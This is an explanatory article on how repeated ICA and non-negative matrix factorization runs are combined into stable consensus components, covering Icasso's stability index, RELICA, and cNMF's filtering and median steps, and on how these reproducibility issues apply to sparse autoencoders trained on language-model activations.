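# Consensus components from repeated ICA and matrix factorization runs, and what carries over to sparse autoencoders

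## Why does the same decomposition give different components each time it is run?

Matrix decomposition is a family of statistical methods for finding recurring patterns, called components, in a table of measurements. Each row of the table is one observation, such as a moment in a brain recording or a tissue sample, and each column is one measured quantity. A decomposition rewrites every row as a weighted sum of the same components. Analysts then try to interpret each component, for example as a heartbeat picked up in the brain recording or a group of genes that switch on together.

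Several of the most useful decomposition methods can give two different sets of components when run twice on the same table, with no indication of which to believe. Since the early 2000s, researchers in signal processing and genomics have dealt with this by running the method many times and keeping the components that recur. Sparse autoencoders, a newer method for studying what neural networks represent, have the same problem, but with thousands of components or more rather than the tens typical of the older methods.

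### One form, different constraints

All of these methods fit the form

data ≈ codes × dictionary

The dictionary is the list of components, each a direction in the space of measurements, and the codes give the amount of each component in each observation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write the general problem as a search for the codes and dictionary with the smallest squared reconstruction error. The methods differ in the constraints they place on these two factors. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, point out that multiplying the codes by any invertible matrix Q and the dictionary by the inverse of Q leaves the product unchanged. An unconstrained factorization therefore has infinitely many equally good answers, and a constraint should be judged by how many of the Qs it excludes.

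Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids nearly all of this variation between runs. Its first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so they don't depend on a random starting point. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, note that the signs are arbitrary and that if two components have exactly equal variance, any rotation of the pair works equally well. Otherwise the components are the same every time, but perpendicular directions of high variance are not necessarily the patterns that produced the data.

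Independent component analysis (ICA) is designed to find those patterns. Its model is x = As, where x is the vector of measurements, s is a vector of hidden sources and A is a "mixing" matrix. The source values are the codes and the columns of A are the dictionary. For example, an electrode on the scalp picks up a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas, and ICA is used to try to recover the separate signals from the recordings of many electrodes. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent and that their values do not follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

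Independence is a stronger condition than the zero correlation that PCA produces. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) illustrates the difference with four equally likely points: (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The two coordinates have zero correlation, but they are not independent, because a first coordinate of −1 forces the second to be 0. The variance is equal in every direction, so PCA has no basis for preferring one set of axes to another. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the points become (±0.71, ±0.71) in all four combinations of sign, and neither coordinate gives any information about the other. To find such a rotation, most ICA algorithms first rescale the data so that the variance is equal in all directions, then look for the rotation whose components are as far from Gaussian as possible.

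Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of both factors to be zero or positive, instead of requiring the components to be independent. The components therefore cannot cancel each other out, which suits data such as pixel brightness or gene activity. Lee and Seung made the method famous in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces and getting components that looked like noses, ears and eyes. No formula gives the answer directly, so the algorithms start from a guess and improve it step by step.

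A sparse autoencoder works on activations, the lists of numbers that a layer inside a neural network produces for each input. In the notation of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b′

The first equation is the encoder, which turns an activation x into codes z. The function σ makes the codes sparse; the popular TopK version keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from z using the dictionary D. Training adjusts W, D and the offsets b and b′ together to reduce the reconstruction error. Each hidden unit is called a feature, and its column of D is its decoder vector.

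Sparse autoencoders differ from the older methods in two ways. A trained encoder produces the codes in one pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for every observation. The dictionary is also overcomplete, meaning that it has more components than the data has dimensions. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the activations have 768 dimensions and the dictionary has 4,096 features, of which 40 are active at a time.

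### Harmless differences and real ones

Two runs can find the same components but return them in a different order or at a different scale, since doubling a component and halving its codes changes nothing. In ICA the sign is also arbitrary. In NMF the sign is fixed, so Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, count a factorization as unique if only order and scale can vary. For sparse autoencoders, only the order is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that standard training holds every decoder vector at length one, which fixes the scale. Sign matters because the usual codes cannot be negative, and a trained dictionary often contains a direction and its near opposite as two separate features.

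To compare two runs, we therefore have to pair up their components first, which requires a measure of similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting from each vector the mean of its entries. For example, u = (5, 4, 3) and v = (5, 2, 5) have dot product 25 + 8 + 15 = 48 and lengths √50 and √54, so their cosine similarity is 0.92. Both vectors have mean 4. Subtracting it leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), whose dot product is 0, so the correlation is also 0 and the apparent similarity came entirely from the shared mean.

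Work on ICA usually compares the recovered source signals by the absolute value of their correlation, so a flipped sign doesn't matter. Work on sparse autoencoders mostly compares decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which a shared offset can inflate. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped Pythia-160M activations into clusters and found that the cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.362. After they subtracted the mean activation from the data, the average fell to 0.002.

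### When there is one right answer

In theory, ICA has a unique solution, up to the order, sign and scale of the components, if the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is square and invertible. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, explain the limit of one Gaussian source by symmetry. A cloud of independent Gaussian values with equal variance is round, so it looks the same however it is rotated. According to *How Many Separable Sources?*, sources that are only slightly non-Gaussian can behave as if they were Gaussian at ordinary sample sizes. ICA then divides them up based on random fluctuations in the sample.

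NMF is unique only under extra conditions, because non-negativity alone may not rule out every Q. Laurberg and colleagues give an example with six observations of three components, in which each observation's code is a different arrangement of the numbers α, 1 and 0, and the dictionary is the transpose of the code matrix. The factorization is unique for α = 0.3 but not for α = 0.7. One rotation turns the code (0.7, 1, 0) into (0.43, 0.13, 1.13), which is a valid alternative, but turns (0.3, 1, 0) into (0.57, −0.13, 0.87), which is ruled out by its negative entry. At α = 0.7, each new component has a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with two of the old ones and 0.29 with the third, so the alternative solution is not just a reordering of the original components. The more the components overlap, the more room there is for such a rotation.

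The stricter uniqueness condition, separability, requires each component to have at least one observation that contains only that component, like a satellite pixel showing a single material. A looser condition requires only that the observations spread far enough towards such pure cases, and the factorization is unique if both factors meet it. Often they do not, and *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that usually only the sparse factor does.

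Overcomplete dictionaries pose a harder problem because an observation has infinitely many possible codes even when the dictionary is known, and only sparsity can select among them. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed that if no two sparse codes produce the same observation, enough random samples typically determine the dictionary and codes up to order and scale. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. They also showed that m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m samples are enough when k of the m components are active at a time, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from m.

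For the Pythia-160M setting above, with m = 4,096 and k = 40, that formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million. The formula is a worst-case guarantee and far fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem offers no practical assurance at this scale. Theory specific to sparse autoencoders offers little more assurance. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where the true features are so rare that more than one is hardly ever active at once. Nelson and colleagues prove a result closer to practice, that two trained autoencoders nearly agree if both reconstruct the data well, features that fire together point in clearly different directions, and the combinations in which they fire are varied enough. They also prove that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but still assign different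 codes to the same activation.

### Why runs differ in practice

Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003), in *Icasso*, name three causes of unreliable ICA components, and all three apply to the other methods too.

An algorithm may stop in a poor local minimum. ICA, NMF and sparse autoencoder training all start from an initial guess, usually a random one, and make small improvements until no more are possible. If the error surface has many local minima, the starting point determines which one the run reaches, and it may not be the lowest. A common remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest error, as Laurberg and colleagues did with 100 starts in one of their NMF experiments.

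That remedy fails when the model does not fit the data. Real data never follow the ICA model exactly, and the objective may then have several equally good minima. In this case, Himberg and Hyvärinen write, the components are "simply not well-defined". Nelson and colleagues showed how much a mismatch can matter by generating artificial data from a known dictionary of 4,096 vectors, using both positive and negative codes, and training ordinary TopK autoencoders, which allow only positive codes. Paired dictionary vectors from two such runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.61. Allowing negative codes raised it to 0.94, and adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on overlapping features raised it above 0.99. On real Pythia-160M activations, the same changes together did not improve agreement over plain TopK, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the remaining obstacle.

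The last cause is the finite sample. Even if the model is exactly right and the algorithm always finds the best solution, a different sample of data gives somewhat different components. This cannot explain disagreement between runs on identical data. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. They attribute this to the many local optima of the training objective. Their result does not settle whether those optima are poor solutions or equally good ones, and better optimization would fix the disagreement only if they are poor.

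Himberg and Hyvärinen run the algorithm many times to see how the components vary. Rerunning it from new random starting points tests algorithmic reliability, or whether a component survives a change of start. Rerunning it on bootstrapped data, made by drawing observations from the original data with replacement, tests statistical reliability, or whether a component survives a change of sample. One can also vary both at once. Their software, Icasso, then clusters the components from all the runs. Picking the single best run would not show which of its components to trust. Hyvärinen argues that a component that turns up almost unchanged in nearly every run is more likely to reflect something real in the data than an accident of the computation.

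Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs were free to disagree. In a sparse autoencoder, randomness can enter through the initial weights or the order of the training data. Brzozowski and Chung point out that some published comparisons varied only the order and started every run from the same dictionary. Those runs may agree at the end only because they started out the same.

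## How does Icasso decide which independent components to trust?

After clustering the components from many runs, Icasso scores each cluster by its tightness and its separation from the other clusters, then returns one member of each cluster as the best estimate of that component. Icasso is a MATLAB package built around FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, but Himberg and Hyvärinen note that the same steps work for any method whose results can be compared with a similarity measure.

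### From repeated runs to clusters

The user fixes the settings of FastICA and runs it M times. Under the model x = As, each run estimates an unmixing matrix W, which recovers the sources as s = Wx, one per row of W. Icasso stacks the rows from all the runs into one matrix, Ŵ, so 15 runs of 20 components give 300 rows. Each row is called an "estimate" because many rows may correspond to the same component.

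Icasso measures the similarity of two estimates by the absolute correlation |r| between their source signals. It doesn't need to compute the signals themselves. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the entries of

R = ŴΣŴᵀ

are the covariances between all pairs of estimated sources. ICA scales every source to a variance of one, so these covariances are also correlations. (On bootstrapped data this holds only approximately, because the variance is one in the resampled data and not exactly one in the original.)

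If the variables in the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ drops out and each entry of R is the dot product of two estimates. The estimates (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a correlation of 0.8, while (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a correlation of −1, so their similarity, the absolute value, is 1.

Icasso clusters the estimates using the dissimilarity 1 − |r|. Each estimate starts as its own cluster. Icasso then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the lowest average dissimilarity between their members, until only one cluster remains. The mergers form a tree, and cutting it at the right level gives any desired number of clusters, L.

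This rule is called average linkage. Single linkage, which compares two clusters by their closest pair of members, is generally more sensitive to noise. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair. In Himberg and Hyvärinen's tests, it merged clusters inconsistently when L was smaller than the number of dimensions in the data.

In Aalto University's *Icasso documentation*, L defaults to the number of dimensions, which usually equals the number of components in each run. Ideally, every cluster then has M members, one from each run. The procedure doesn't enforce this, so a cluster can contain two estimates from one run and none from another.

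Icasso compares every pair of estimates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of estimates. The documentation, last updated in 2010, gives a practical limit of 1,000 to 2,000 estimates and lists 50 runs of 15 components as a reasonable size. A single run of Nelson and colleagues' autoencoder, with its 4,096 features, would exceed that limit.

### The stability index

The stability index, Iq, is the average similarity inside a cluster minus the average similarity between its members and everything outside. For a cluster C that contains n of the K estimates,

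Iq(C) = (1/n²) Σ |rᵢⱼ| (i and j both in C) − (1/(n(K − n))) Σ |rᵢⱼ| (i in C, j outside C)

The index equals 1 if all the cluster's members are identical and uncorrelated with every estimate outside the cluster. This is possible with FastICA, which forces the components of a run to be uncorrelated, but not with an overcomplete dictionary, whose vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

Suppose that three runs of two components produce two clusters, A and B, with three estimates each. Any two members of A have a similarity of 0.95, any two members of B have a similarity of 0.5, and the similarity between the clusters is 0.1 throughout. The sum inside A has nine terms: six between different estimates and three between an estimate and itself, which are always 1. The calculation is

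- A: (6 × 0.95 + 3 × 1)/9 − 0.1 = 0.967 − 0.1 ≈ 0.87
- B: (6 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/9 − 0.1 = 0.667 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57

Icasso therefore ranks A above B. The threshold for trusting a cluster is a convention. According to *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI*, a brain-imaging study that ran ICA 500 times, most studies set it between 0.8 and 0.9. B fails at any threshold in that range, and A passes unless the threshold is close to 0.9.

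### How a component found once can score near 1

The three self-similarities in each of those sums inflate the score. If the n members of a cluster have an average similarity of s to one another, the formula gives an inside average of s + (1 − s)/n. The extra (1 − s)/n is largest for small, loose clusters. With s = 0.5 and an outside similarity of 0.1, Iq is 0.65 for a cluster of two, 0.57 for a cluster of three and 0.43 for a cluster of 15. The score therefore falls as runs are added, even though the agreement between them has not changed.

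A cluster with only one member has an inside average of 1, because its estimate is compared only with itself, so its Iq is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A component found in only one run would therefore rank above cluster A, which appeared almost unchanged in every run.

Unlike the published formula, the software gives no score to a cluster with only one member, according to Aalto University's *Main functions*, the list of the package's commands. A cluster of two still gets a score, and anyone who programs the formula as printed will get the misleading value for single estimates too. stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, the documentation for a Python version, gives the formula with the self-similarities included.

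The remedy is to consider cluster size as well as Iq. *Cross-ISI for Consistent Run Selection*, a guide from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes Icasso as keeping only clusters whose size is within a set range and whose Iq is above a threshold. CRG-CNAG's *RobustICA*, another Python package, builds a minimum size into the clustering. Its default method starts a cluster only where the number of estimates lying close together is at least half the number of runs, so a component found in only a handful of runs never becomes a cluster.

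Cluster size alone can also mislead, since a cluster of 15 estimates may include two from the same run. The gene-activity analysis in *Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function* avoids this by counting the distinct runs in each cluster and requiring a minimum fraction of them.

Cluster sizes also vary with the algorithm. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* counted the clusters whose size differed from the number of runs, using brain scans made during sensory stimulation. Over a range of run counts, the total was 21 for FastICA, 48 for COMBI and zero for Infomax, an older and usually slower algorithm. On scans made during a movement task, the totals were 6, 13 and zero, respectively. Such clusters tend to come at least in pairs, because when the number of clusters equals the number of components per run, an extra member in one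 cluster leaves another one short.

### Choosing one estimate from each cluster

Icasso represents a cluster by its centrotype, the member with the highest total similarity to the other members. Suppose a cluster contains estimates a, b and c, with similarities of 0.95 between a and b, 0.90 between a and c, and 0.80 between b and c. The totals are 1.85 for a, 1.75 for b and 1.70 for c, so a is the centrotype.

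Users can average the cluster instead, but they must first align the signs of its members, because copies of a component with opposite signs would cancel out. The centrotype avoids this step and is always an estimate the algorithm actually produced. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider either choice more reliable than an estimate from a single run.

Centrotypes can come from different runs, so unlike the components of a single run, they are usually not exactly uncorrelated with one another. Aalto University advises users who need uncorrelated components to restore that property afterwards. UMBC adds that a single representative loses information if a cluster mixes more than one type of component. GIFT, a widely used toolbox for ICA of brain scans, therefore uses the clusters to choose one run and returns all of that run's components. It chooses the run whose components are closest, on average,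 to the centrotypes of the clusters that passed the size and quality checks. The clusters still show which components are reliable.

### Why new data test something that new starts do not

When only the starting point changes, every run uses the same data, including any chance features of that sample. For example, a knock on the equipment might leave one huge spike at a single time point in a recording. A signal that is almost flat except for one spike is about as non-Gaussian as possible, so every run could find it from any starting point, and the resulting cluster would be tight and complete.

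Bootstrapping would expose a component that depends on a single spike. With N observations, the chance that a bootstrapped data set omits a given one is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%, and runs on data without the spike could not find the component. Most fragile components depend on more than one observation, so they would not disappear completely. They would still shift from one resample to the next, while a component with support throughout the recording would barely change.

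Bootstrapping from a fixed start does not fully isolate the effect of the sample, because a small change in the data can also lead the algorithm to a different local minimum. A loose cluster may therefore reflect sampling variation or local minima. Comparing the bootstrap results with runs from new starts on unchanged data helps to tell the two apart.

Bootstrapping whole trials or whole people is a harder test of a component than bootstrapping single time points. Neighbouring time points in a brain recording are nearly alike, so a bootstrap of single points usually keeps a close substitute for any it drops. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* drew 1,084 participants with replacement from the original 1,084 for each run, so a high Iq there means that a component does not depend much on which people were in the study.

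An Iq value is therefore hard to interpret unless you know what varied between runs. The single MATLAB command that runs the full Icasso procedure always varies both the starting point and the data. In stabilized-ica, new starting points are standard and bootstrapping is optional.

### A test on a brain recording

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried Icasso on about two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields from brain activity. The recording had 122 channels and 17,730 samples. It contained signals from known sources outside the brain, including eye movements, the heart, muscles and a digital watch, which made it a good test of whether the most stable components corresponded to real signals.

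They first used PCA to reduce the 122 channels to 20 dimensions, to limit noise and overfitting. They then ran FastICA 15 times from new random starts and grouped the 300 resulting estimates into 20 clusters. The reported ranking comes from these runs, so it measures only algorithmic reliability.

When they plotted the clusters in order of Iq, the curve had a "knee", where the values began to fall more steeply, after about ten clusters. They treated 11 clusters as the most robust. Two of these matched eye movements, one the heartbeat, two the muscle activity of biting, and one the watch. The 11 included all the strong disturbances they knew of.

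Himberg and Hyvärinen had no explanation for the other five. One of them was among the four most stable components every time they repeated the analysis. It also remained well estimated when they bootstrapped the data, and when they replaced kurtosis, the measure of non-Gaussianity in the main test, with a different one. They called it "extremely interesting" but could not say whether it had a physiological cause. The biting components, whose cause was known, were less stable, especially under the alternative measure.

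Iq measures how consistently ICA finds a signal, not where the signal comes from. The watch's signal, for example, ranked well above the knee although it has nothing to do with the brain. Still, the known signals give some reason to take a stable component seriously.

### How many clusters?

The ranking depends on L, the number of clusters. Himberg and Hyvärinen tried to set L automatically using five validity indices, which are formulas for choosing the most natural way to divide a set of points into groups. For the run described above, three of the indices gave 9, 12 and 21 clusters. The other two gave 2 clusters in every experiment.

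Some of these cluster counts are unsuitable. With 2 clusters, many components that ICA had separated within each run would be grouped together. With 21, no run could have a component in every cluster, because each run has only 20.

The choice of L affected the most stable components less than this disagreement suggests. Reducing L from 20 to 13 left the 11 robust clusters unchanged and merged the other nine into two. Reducing it to 9 would have forced some of the robust clusters to merge as well.

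Himberg and Hyvärinen left the number of clusters to the user because the best value also depends on the application and on subjective judgement. They recommend starting with as many clusters as the data have dimensions and examining the ranked Iq values. Icasso also maps the estimates as points, placing similar ones close together and outlining each cluster. A reliable component appears as a small, dense patch, and lines between the points show which clusters are close to merging. Choosing how many components to extract in each run is a separate and harder decision because it can change the components themselves.

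### RAICAR and RELICA

Two later methods also use repeated runs but combine the results differently. Yang and colleagues introduced RAICAR ("ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility") in 2008 for functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. RAICAR matches components across runs by their correlations, rather than clustering them freely, so that each group contains one component from each run. It then ranks the groups by how strongly their members correlate across runs, and averages the members that agree well enough to produce the final estimate.

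Matching solves the problem with components found only once, because such a component cannot form its own group and its poor partners from the other runs lower its score. However, every run must supply a partner, even if it contains no real match. If one run splits a component into two halves, only one half can join the group.

*RELICA*, short for "reliable ICA", addresses the digital watch problem by adding a test of physical plausibility. Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues (2014) applied it to electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Activity in one small patch of the brain's surface should produce a scalp pattern much like that of a single dipole, a tiny source of current with a position and a direction. A component's "dipolarity" is the percentage of the variance in its scalp pattern that the best-fitting dipole explains.

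Their data came from 14 volunteers doing a memory task while wearing 71 electrodes. For each volunteer, they ran ICA on 150 bootstrapped data sets, resampling whole trials and using a new random start each time. They grouped the resulting components into 71 clusters by average linkage and scored the clusters with the same formula as Iq. They preferred Infomax to FastICA because about 20% of the FastICA runs failed to converge. The median stability score was 90% with Infomax and 81% with FastICA.

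RELICA counts a component as reliable if it passes two thresholds, 95% for stability and 85% for dipolarity. A stable component that is not dipole-like may be an outside disturbance or a mixture of sources that ICA could not separate. Unstable components may be discarded, but Artoni and colleagues suggest first checking some of them in other people, since a real but weak or intermittent source can also produce a loose cluster.

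On average, only 15 of the 71 clusters per person passed both tests. Electrical interference from the power supply was highly stable but failed the dipolarity test, so Iq alone would not have excluded it. However, the dipolarity test does not separate brain activity from eye blinks and neck-muscle activity, which also passed because their scalp patterns resemble those of a single dipole.

Stability and dipolarity were only loosely related (R² = 0.25), so dipolarity adds information that more runs would not provide. It depends on knowing what a real source should look like on the scalp, knowledge that is specific to this kind of recording.

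In RELICA, Artoni and colleagues excluded any run that placed two or more components in the same cluster, because they had found that such runs had often failed to converge. This is a sensible way to remove failed runs, but it also removes some of the disagreement that the stability score is supposed to measure. If the excluded runs include valid alternative solutions, the remaining clusters will look more stable than they are.

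## How does consensus NMF merge many runs into one set of gene programs?

A year after Icasso appeared, Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004) ran NMF repeatedly in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*. They wanted to sort tumour samples into types by their gene activity, so they compared how each run grouped the samples, not the components. Consensus NMF (cNMF), published in 2019, clusters the components and builds one dictionary from them.

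### Which samples end up together

Such data typically cover thousands of genes but fewer than 100 samples. NMF summarizes the genes with k components, which Brunet and colleagues call metagenes, and gives each sample one code per metagene. They group each sample by the metagene with its highest code, so each run divides the samples into at most k groups.

For each run, Brunet and colleagues fill in a connectivity matrix with a row and a column for every sample. An entry is 1 if the two samples are in the same group and 0 otherwise. They average these matrices to get the consensus matrix, whose entries are the share of runs in which two samples fell into the same group. They add runs until the consensus matrix stops changing, which usually takes 20 to 100 runs. Each run returns its components in a different order, but this doesn't matter because the matrices record only which samples are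 together.

If every run groups the samples in the same way, every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1. The cophenetic correlation measures how well the matrix fits a clean grouping. The distance between two samples is 1 minus their entry, and average linkage, which Icasso also uses, builds a tree from these distances. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between the distances and the heights at which the tree joins each pair of samples.

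Suppose that in ten runs, samples a and b are grouped together eight times, a and c three times, and b and c once. The distances are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The tree joins a and b at 0.2, then adds c at 0.8, the average of 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation between (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though three of the ten runs departed from the usual grouping. A high correlation alone therefore means little, so Brunet and colleagues look for the value of k at which the correlation begins to fall.

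They tested the method on bone marrow samples from 38 people with leukemia. The samples came from two main forms of the disease, one of which has a B-cell and a T-cell subtype. With k = 2, NMF separated the two main forms but misplaced two samples. With k = 3, it also separated the subtypes and put 36 of the 38 samples in the expected group. With k = 4, it found a fourth group that was stable across runs but had no clear biological meaning.

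In *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, Frigyesi and Höglund (2008) objected that k metagenes need not define k groups. Two metagenes could define four groups, for example, if some samples use only the first, some only the second, some both and some neither. Assigning each sample to the metagene with the highest code hides this overlap. They also pointed out that the cophenetic correlation varies with the number of groups even for random data, so a change in the score does not always reflect real structure.

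A consensus matrix also doesn't determine which run's metagenes to use. Frigyesi and Höglund took them from the run with the lowest error among 100 runs. That choice can be arbitrary, since *An optimal pairwise merge algorithm improves the quality and consistency* (2024) shows that NMF runs with nearly the same error can have different components.

### Why single cells need more than groups

Kotliar, Veres and colleagues developed cNMF for single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells (*Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, 2019). They call the components "gene expression programs" and the codes "usages". An identity program is the pattern of gene activity that marks one cell type, such as muscle, and an activity program is the pattern for a process that many cell types can carry out, such as cell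 division.

A dividing muscle cell uses both kinds of program, so assigning it only to its strongest one leaves out the other and can mislead. For example, an earlier analysis of brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory, had labelled one group of cells "proliferative precursors" because their cell-division genes were so active. When Kotliar and colleagues separated the division programs from the identity programs, they found that the group contained several cell types, including immature muscle and dopamine-producing neurons.

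To keep the mixtures, they clustered the programs rather than the cells. They adapted the procedure from *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013), where it was developed for patterns of mutation.

### Running NMF and stacking the programs

Kotliar and colleagues first select the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most relative to its average level. They divide each gene's values by their standard deviation so a few very active genes don't dominate the fit. They don't subtract the mean, because NMF cannot handle the negative values that would result.

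They then run NMF R times on the same table with the same number of components, K, changing only the random seed. Run r gives

C ≈ U⁽ʳ⁾G⁽ʳ⁾

where C is the scaled table of cells by genes, U⁽ʳ⁾ holds the usages and each of the K rows of G⁽ʳ⁾ is a program. Repetition keeps a single poor local minimum from determining the result, but since every run uses the same cells, cNMF tests only algorithmic reliability.

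Because the scale of an NMF component is arbitrary, two copies of one program could look far apart only because one is longer. To prevent this, cNMF divides each program g by its length:

g̃ = g / ‖g‖

It then stacks the programs from all the runs into one table with RK rows. With 200 runs of 14 programs each, the table has 2,800 rows.

### The outlier filter

Before clustering, cNMF removes programs that too few other runs reproduced. For each program, it finds the L nearest neighbours in the stacked table and computes the average distance to them:

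D(g̃) = (1/L) Σ ‖g̃ − g̃ₙ‖, summed over the L nearest neighbours g̃ₙ, with L = ρR

Consensus NMF keeps the program only if D is below a threshold, τ. The other setting, ρ, is roughly the share of runs that must contain a close match. Kotliar and colleagues use ρ = 0.3 throughout.

With 200 runs, L is 60. Suppose 150 runs find nearly the same program, with copies about 0.02 apart. All 60 nearest neighbours of any copy are then other copies, and D is about 0.02. Now suppose that only 20 runs find a second program. Each copy has 19 close neighbours, also 0.02 away, and the other 41 must be different programs, at a distance of perhaps 0.9. The average is

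D = (19 × 0.02 + 41 × 0.9)/60 ≈ 0.62

so the filter removes all 20 copies. A component found only once, which can score near 1 under Icasso's published formula, has no close neighbours and never reaches the clustering step.

The filter is also meant to remove programs that a run has split or merged. Kotliar and colleagues found that poor solutions often divided one true program between two components, combined two true programs in one, or did both. The two errors tend to occur together when K is fixed, because a run that uses two components for one program has one fewer for the rest and may have to combine two other programs in a single component.

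The filter removes most of these errors because they are infrequent. But it can't identify merges, so it would keep one that occurred in the same form in 40% of the runs. It would also remove a true program that appeared in only 20%.

Kotliar and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that they had first used ρ = 0.35 for the simulated data, and that changing it to 0.3 did not affect the results. They suggest making L larger than any small group of similar programs the user wants to exclude.

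### How close is close enough?

Users choose τ by eye from a histogram of D for all the programs. The reproducible programs form a peak near zero and the outliers form a long tail, so users set τ where the tail begins. Kotliar and colleagues used 0.03 for their simulations and between 0.04 and 0.10 for four real datasets.

These thresholds are strict. For two vectors of length one, distance and cosine similarity are related by

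distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

A distance of 0.10 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995, and 0.03 to more than 0.999. Repeated NMF runs on these data evidently returned many of their programs almost unchanged. The variance scaling does not subtract each gene's mean, so some of the similarity may come from an offset shared by all programs. That offset cannot explain why copies of one program are so much closer together than different programs are.

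Other users have set very different thresholds:

| Source | τ | Equivalent cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Example commands for the software | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| Kotliar and colleagues, simulations | 0.03 | 0.9996 |
| Kotliar and colleagues, brain organoids | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Study of Crohn's disease | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Study of lung tumour organoids | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first value comes from *Consensus NMF (cNMF)*, the PyPI download page for the authors' software. The Crohn's disease study, *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches*, used a threshold of 0.2, which removed 5% of the programs from 100 runs. The lung study, *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states*, used 0.5.

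For a second type of data, the Crohn's disease study used a reimplementation of cNMF with a threshold of 2.0. With programs of length one, this threshold filters out nothing, because two non-negative vectors of length one are never more than √2 (about 1.41) apart. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "cNMF" how closely the runs had to agree.

### Clusters and medians

cNMF groups the remaining programs by k-means clustering. This method starts with K provisional centres, assigns each program to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its programs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It brings together the copies of each program from the different runs. Stray programs can pull a centre away from the true copies or take up a cluster of their own, which is why the filter comes first.

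K-means always returns K clusters. If the filter had removed every copy of one program, K − 1 tight groups would remain, and k-means would have to split one of them in two. The consensus dictionary would then contain two nearly identical programs and lack the one that was removed. Users can look for such problems in cNMF's plot of the distances between all the programs, where each sound cluster should form a clean block.

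Each cluster then becomes one consensus program. For every gene, cNMF takes the median of its weights across the cluster:

consensus weight of gene j in program k = median of the weights of gene j in cluster k

The median limits the influence of any faulty copies that passed the filter. If a gene's weights in five copies are 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.90, the median is 0.30, while the mean is 0.42. cNMF then rescales each consensus program so that its weights sum to 1.

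Unlike Icasso's centrotype, a median program may not match any run exactly, because its weight for one gene can come from one run and its weight for the next gene from another. If the cluster is tight, the difference is small. In a loose cluster, the median could combine parts of two distinct solutions, so the method relies on the filter to leave only close copies.

NMF programs don't need sign alignment before this step, but Kotliar and colleagues had to align the signs of the components in the consensus version of ICA they built for comparison.

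### Refitting the usages

The consensus programs don't yet have usages, because each run fitted its usages to its own version of the programs. cNMF therefore holds the consensus programs fixed and, for each cell, finds the usages that minimize

‖c − Σ uₖgₖ‖², with every uₖ ≥ 0

where c is the cell's row of the scaled table, gₖ is the k-th consensus program and uₖ is its usage. This is a non-negative least-squares problem. With the programs fixed, every local minimum is also a global one, so the refit does not bring back the dependence on a random start.

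For example, take two programs over three genes, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8), and a cell with values (4, 1.5, 2). Usages of 5 and 2.5 reproduce the cell exactly. Rescaling them to sum to 1 attributes 67% of the cell's activity to the first program and 33% to the second.

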